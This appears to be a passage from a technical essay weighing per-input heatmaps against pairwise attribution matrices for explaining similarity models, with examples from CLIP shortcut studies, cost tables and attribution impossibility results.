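Two heatmaps, one per frame, might have revealed the flag and the red object just as well. The flag looks the same in both frames, so it matches itself strongly across them, and its row total includes that match. It would be bright in both heatmaps unless mismatches with the rest of the other frame cancelled most of the total. Eberle and colleagues show no per-input heatmaps of these frames, so their study does not establish that finding the flag required pairwise scores.

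To cope with the footballer's movement, the model has to match the player on the right of one frame with the player further left in the next. Two heatmaps that each highlight the player are consistent with this, but also with matches between the player and the background. So the pair matrix was needed to confirm that the model had followed the player, though it was probably unnecessary for discovering the flag.

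Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) come closer to a comparison in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. They applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and found that it rated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they carried text-like annotations. The original CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner of each photograph. Several models matched pictures of fish by the people holding them.

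Kauffmann and colleagues did not draw per-input heatmaps of these similarity scores. They did, however, train classifiers on the same embeddings and explain them with ordinary LRP heatmaps, which highlighted the same annotations, logos and people. For the X-rays, they write the classifier as a weighted sum of similarities to the training scans xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ s(x, xᵢ) + θ = e(x) · (Σᵢ αᵢ e(xᵢ)) + θ

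Apart from the constant θ, this is a similarity score between the input scan and a weighted mixture of training scans. The classifier's heatmap is therefore a per-input heatmap, and it was enough to expose the annotations. Averaging the heatmaps over groups of scans also showed that annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19.

The comparison is indirect because the classifiers needed labels, unlike BiLRP, and because Kauffmann and colleagues used the classifier heatmaps to follow up shortcuts that BiLRP had already shown. But a per-input heatmap of a similarity score needs no labels either. If it highlights a logo or an annotation, the reader can see that something is wrong without knowing what that feature matched in the other input.

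### When only the match is wrong

A heatmap fails to expose a model's flaw when no highlighted region looks suspicious. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. In pictures of garbage trucks, the network relied on the trucks rather than on logos, so two heatmaps would have made it look better than CLIP. BiLRP showed that the network failed to distinguish parts of the truck, such as the wheels and the roof, and matched features merely because they belonged to the same class of object.

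Whether this matters depends on the use. Confusing wheels with roofs does little harm if the model only has to recognise garbage trucks, but it would ruin a search for trucks with similar wheels. Similarly, for Hamilton and colleagues' pictures of people playing with dogs in different arrangements, a heatmap is enough to check that the model used the people and the dogs. But it doesn't show which parts of the two pictures correspond, so it can't be used to transfer labels between them, which is one of the uses they propose for second-order maps.

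It therefore makes sense to start with the two heatmaps. If they highlight a logo or a corner flag, the problem is already visible. If they highlight several legitimate regions and the application depends on which regions match between the two inputs, the next step is to compute a pair matrix.

### The cost of a pair matrix

At two backward passes per embedding dimension, a pair matrix for a single pair costs far more than a heatmap:

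| Explanation of one pair | Backward passes |
|---|---|
| Two heatmaps, gradient×input or LRP | 2 |
| Pair matrix, VGG-16 projected to 100 dimensions | 200 |
| Pair matrix, VGG-16 with all 8,192 outputs | 16,384 |
| Two integrated gradients heatmaps, 2,500 steps | 5,000 |
| Pair matrix with integrated Jacobians, 768 dimensions, 2,500 steps | 3,840,000 |

The last row assumes 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders. Möller and colleagues stopped at 2,500 steps because of limited computing resources. In their best model, S-MPNet, 50 steps were enough at the ninth layer, but the seventh layer needed 1,000 steps to reduce the average error to 0.002. At shallower layers, the error had not started to converge after 2,500 steps. But in an equally deep RoBERTa model, the error was converging at every layer by then, and had fallen to about 0.01 even at the input.

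An integrated gradients heatmap also converges slowly, because it uses the same averaged derivatives. The pair matrix takes more computation because it requires computing them separately for every embedding dimension.

For a large collection, pairwise explanations can require fewer backward passes than heatmaps. An image's h maps, one per embedding dimension, do not depend on its partner, so one can store and reuse them. Explaining every pair among 1,000 images with h = 100 takes 100,000 backward passes, after which each pair matrix needs only multiplication and addition. Drawing both heatmaps for every pair with a separate backward pass each time takes 999,000. Weighting the stored maps by the partner's embedding also gives the heatmaps.

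### Too many entries to read

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two such images have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs between them. Kauffmann and colleagues add up the scores of these pairs to get one score for each pair of patches, leave out scores close to zero, and draw the rest as lines between the two images.

Leaving out small entries can be misleading. In Möller and colleagues' study, the top 5% of token pairs summed to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 points. Two sentences of 12 tokens have 144 pairs, so a drawing that connects the top 5% would have about seven lines. Bringing the standard deviation below 5 points would take at least 113 lines, and bringing it below 2 points would take at least 133. A drawing of the strongest pairs may show some important matches, but it does not account for the score. The two heatmaps have only 24 values in total,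 but each heatmap includes the contributions of all 144 pairs.

### What happens inside one input

A pair matrix has no entries for pairs of features within the same input, although these features often matter together. Möller and colleagues give an example where the model relates "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. The matrix has separate entries for "not" with "bad" and for "good" with "bad", but it cannot show that "good" supports the match only because "not" is in the same sentence.

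Hessian×Product can miss a feature that the score depends on. Let an encoder e(x) output the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network without biases can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) when both features are non-negative. For x = y = (1, 2), the score is 1 × 1 = 1. Near this input, only the smaller feature affects the output, so Hessian×Product assigns the whole score to the pair of x₁ and y₁. But setting x₂ to zero lowers the score to zero. The heatmap of x is (1, 0), so it misses x₂ too.

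*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) looks for such groups of features in image classifiers. It starts from an important pixel, uses second derivatives to find other pixels that interact with it, and repeats this until the group reaches a maximum size. It then scores the group as a whole. The same procedure could work on a similarity score if the partner is fixed. *H-Sets* uses second derivatives only to find the groups, because they can vanish where the model's output is locally flat and so understate an interaction. Hessian×Product has a related weakness, since its entries for a feature are zero wherever the encoder does not respond to small changes in that feature.

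In transformers, even the rows and columns are hard to interpret. Each layer mixes information between positions, so Möller and colleagues describe the intermediate representations as corresponding to the contexts of tokens. By a late layer, the vector at the position of "good" may contain the meaning "not good", so an entry for that position no longer describes the word alone. Heatmaps computed at the same layer have the same problem. Attributing the score to the original tokens would avoid it, but integration converges most slowly in the early layers.

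### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Users often expect that strengthening a feature with a positive attribution will raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this expectation can be wrong for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is "linear" in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

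Integrated gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two encoders whose outputs move in opposite directions when that feature increases. For example, two encoders with one feature, x, and one output might both return 0 at the reference input x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The first encoder's output is x/2, while the second's rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls as 3 − x. Integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases because the output changes by 1 between the reference and the input. But raising x from 2 to 2.1 increases the first output to 1.05 and lowers the second to 0.9.

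Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such models for any two behaviours near x that a user might want to tell apart. The result requires a rich enough class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, and the reference must extend beyond the neighbourhood of x. They treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test. Its sensitivity and specificity, the worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour, add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

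Their paper does not discuss pair matrices, but its general theorem covers models with several outputs, including encoders. Suppose the partner has a single feature and an embedding of 3, measured from a zero reference. Both encoders in the example then give a pair matrix with the single entry 1 × 3 = 3, but raising x to 2.1 changes the score to 3.15 with one encoder and 2.7 with the other. More generally, one can keep one half of a dual encoder and replace the other with a network that has the same attributions for every embedding component but behaves differently near x, and the pair matrix will stay the same.

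The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that attributions mislead for typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image tests used individual pixels as features, so larger patches might give better results.

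Every method studied still recovers the behaviour of a linear model, and a gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not cover ReLU networks without biases as a class, because they cannot represent its counterexamples. In these networks, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient×input, so dividing a feature's attribution by that feature's value, if it is non-zero, gives the exact local slope. However, the slope may not predict the effect of covering a whole patch, because that is not a small change.

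Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too steeply. Checking one suspected match can take far fewer evaluations. To test whether the model matches a wheel to a roof, one can cover the two regions and compute the four-term difference from only four scores, although the result depends on what covers them.

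### From one pair to other inputs

Another objection, which applies to all attributions, is that they describe the inputs someone chose to explain and provide little evidence about different ones. If an attribution highlights a corner flag in one video, we still don't know whether the model relies on stationary objects in others. We might learn as much from how the model scores a varied set of test examples.

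This objection also applies to pair matrices, and there are more possible explanations for similarity models than for classifiers. A thousand images give a classifier a thousand predictions to explain, but give a similarity model 499,500 pairs. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a similarity model comprehensively would require a way to screen many pairs and their explanations.

Even for the pair at hand, a highlighted match may not mean what it seems to. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but can help a model remove noise. Suppose x₁ measures an object plus background brightness, x₂ measures the background alone, and the encoder computes x₁ − x₂. For x = (5, 2) and y = (4, 1), both embeddings are 3 and the score is 9:

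| | y₁ = 4 | y₂ = 1 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 5 | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| x₂ = 2 | −8 | 2 | −6 |

The encoder subtracts the background so that it has no effect, and brightening it in either picture leaves the score at 9. A reader could still mistake the entry of 2 for a spurious match between the two backgrounds, and could misread the heatmap's value of −6 for x₂ in a similar way.

An explanation can still suggest what to test on other inputs. After finding that CLIP relied on the logo in pictures of garbage trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images of trucks. The accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and in 55.1% of its errors, it now labelled another kind of truck as a garbage truck. After they removed the five early-layer feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with the logo returned to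 85.0%.
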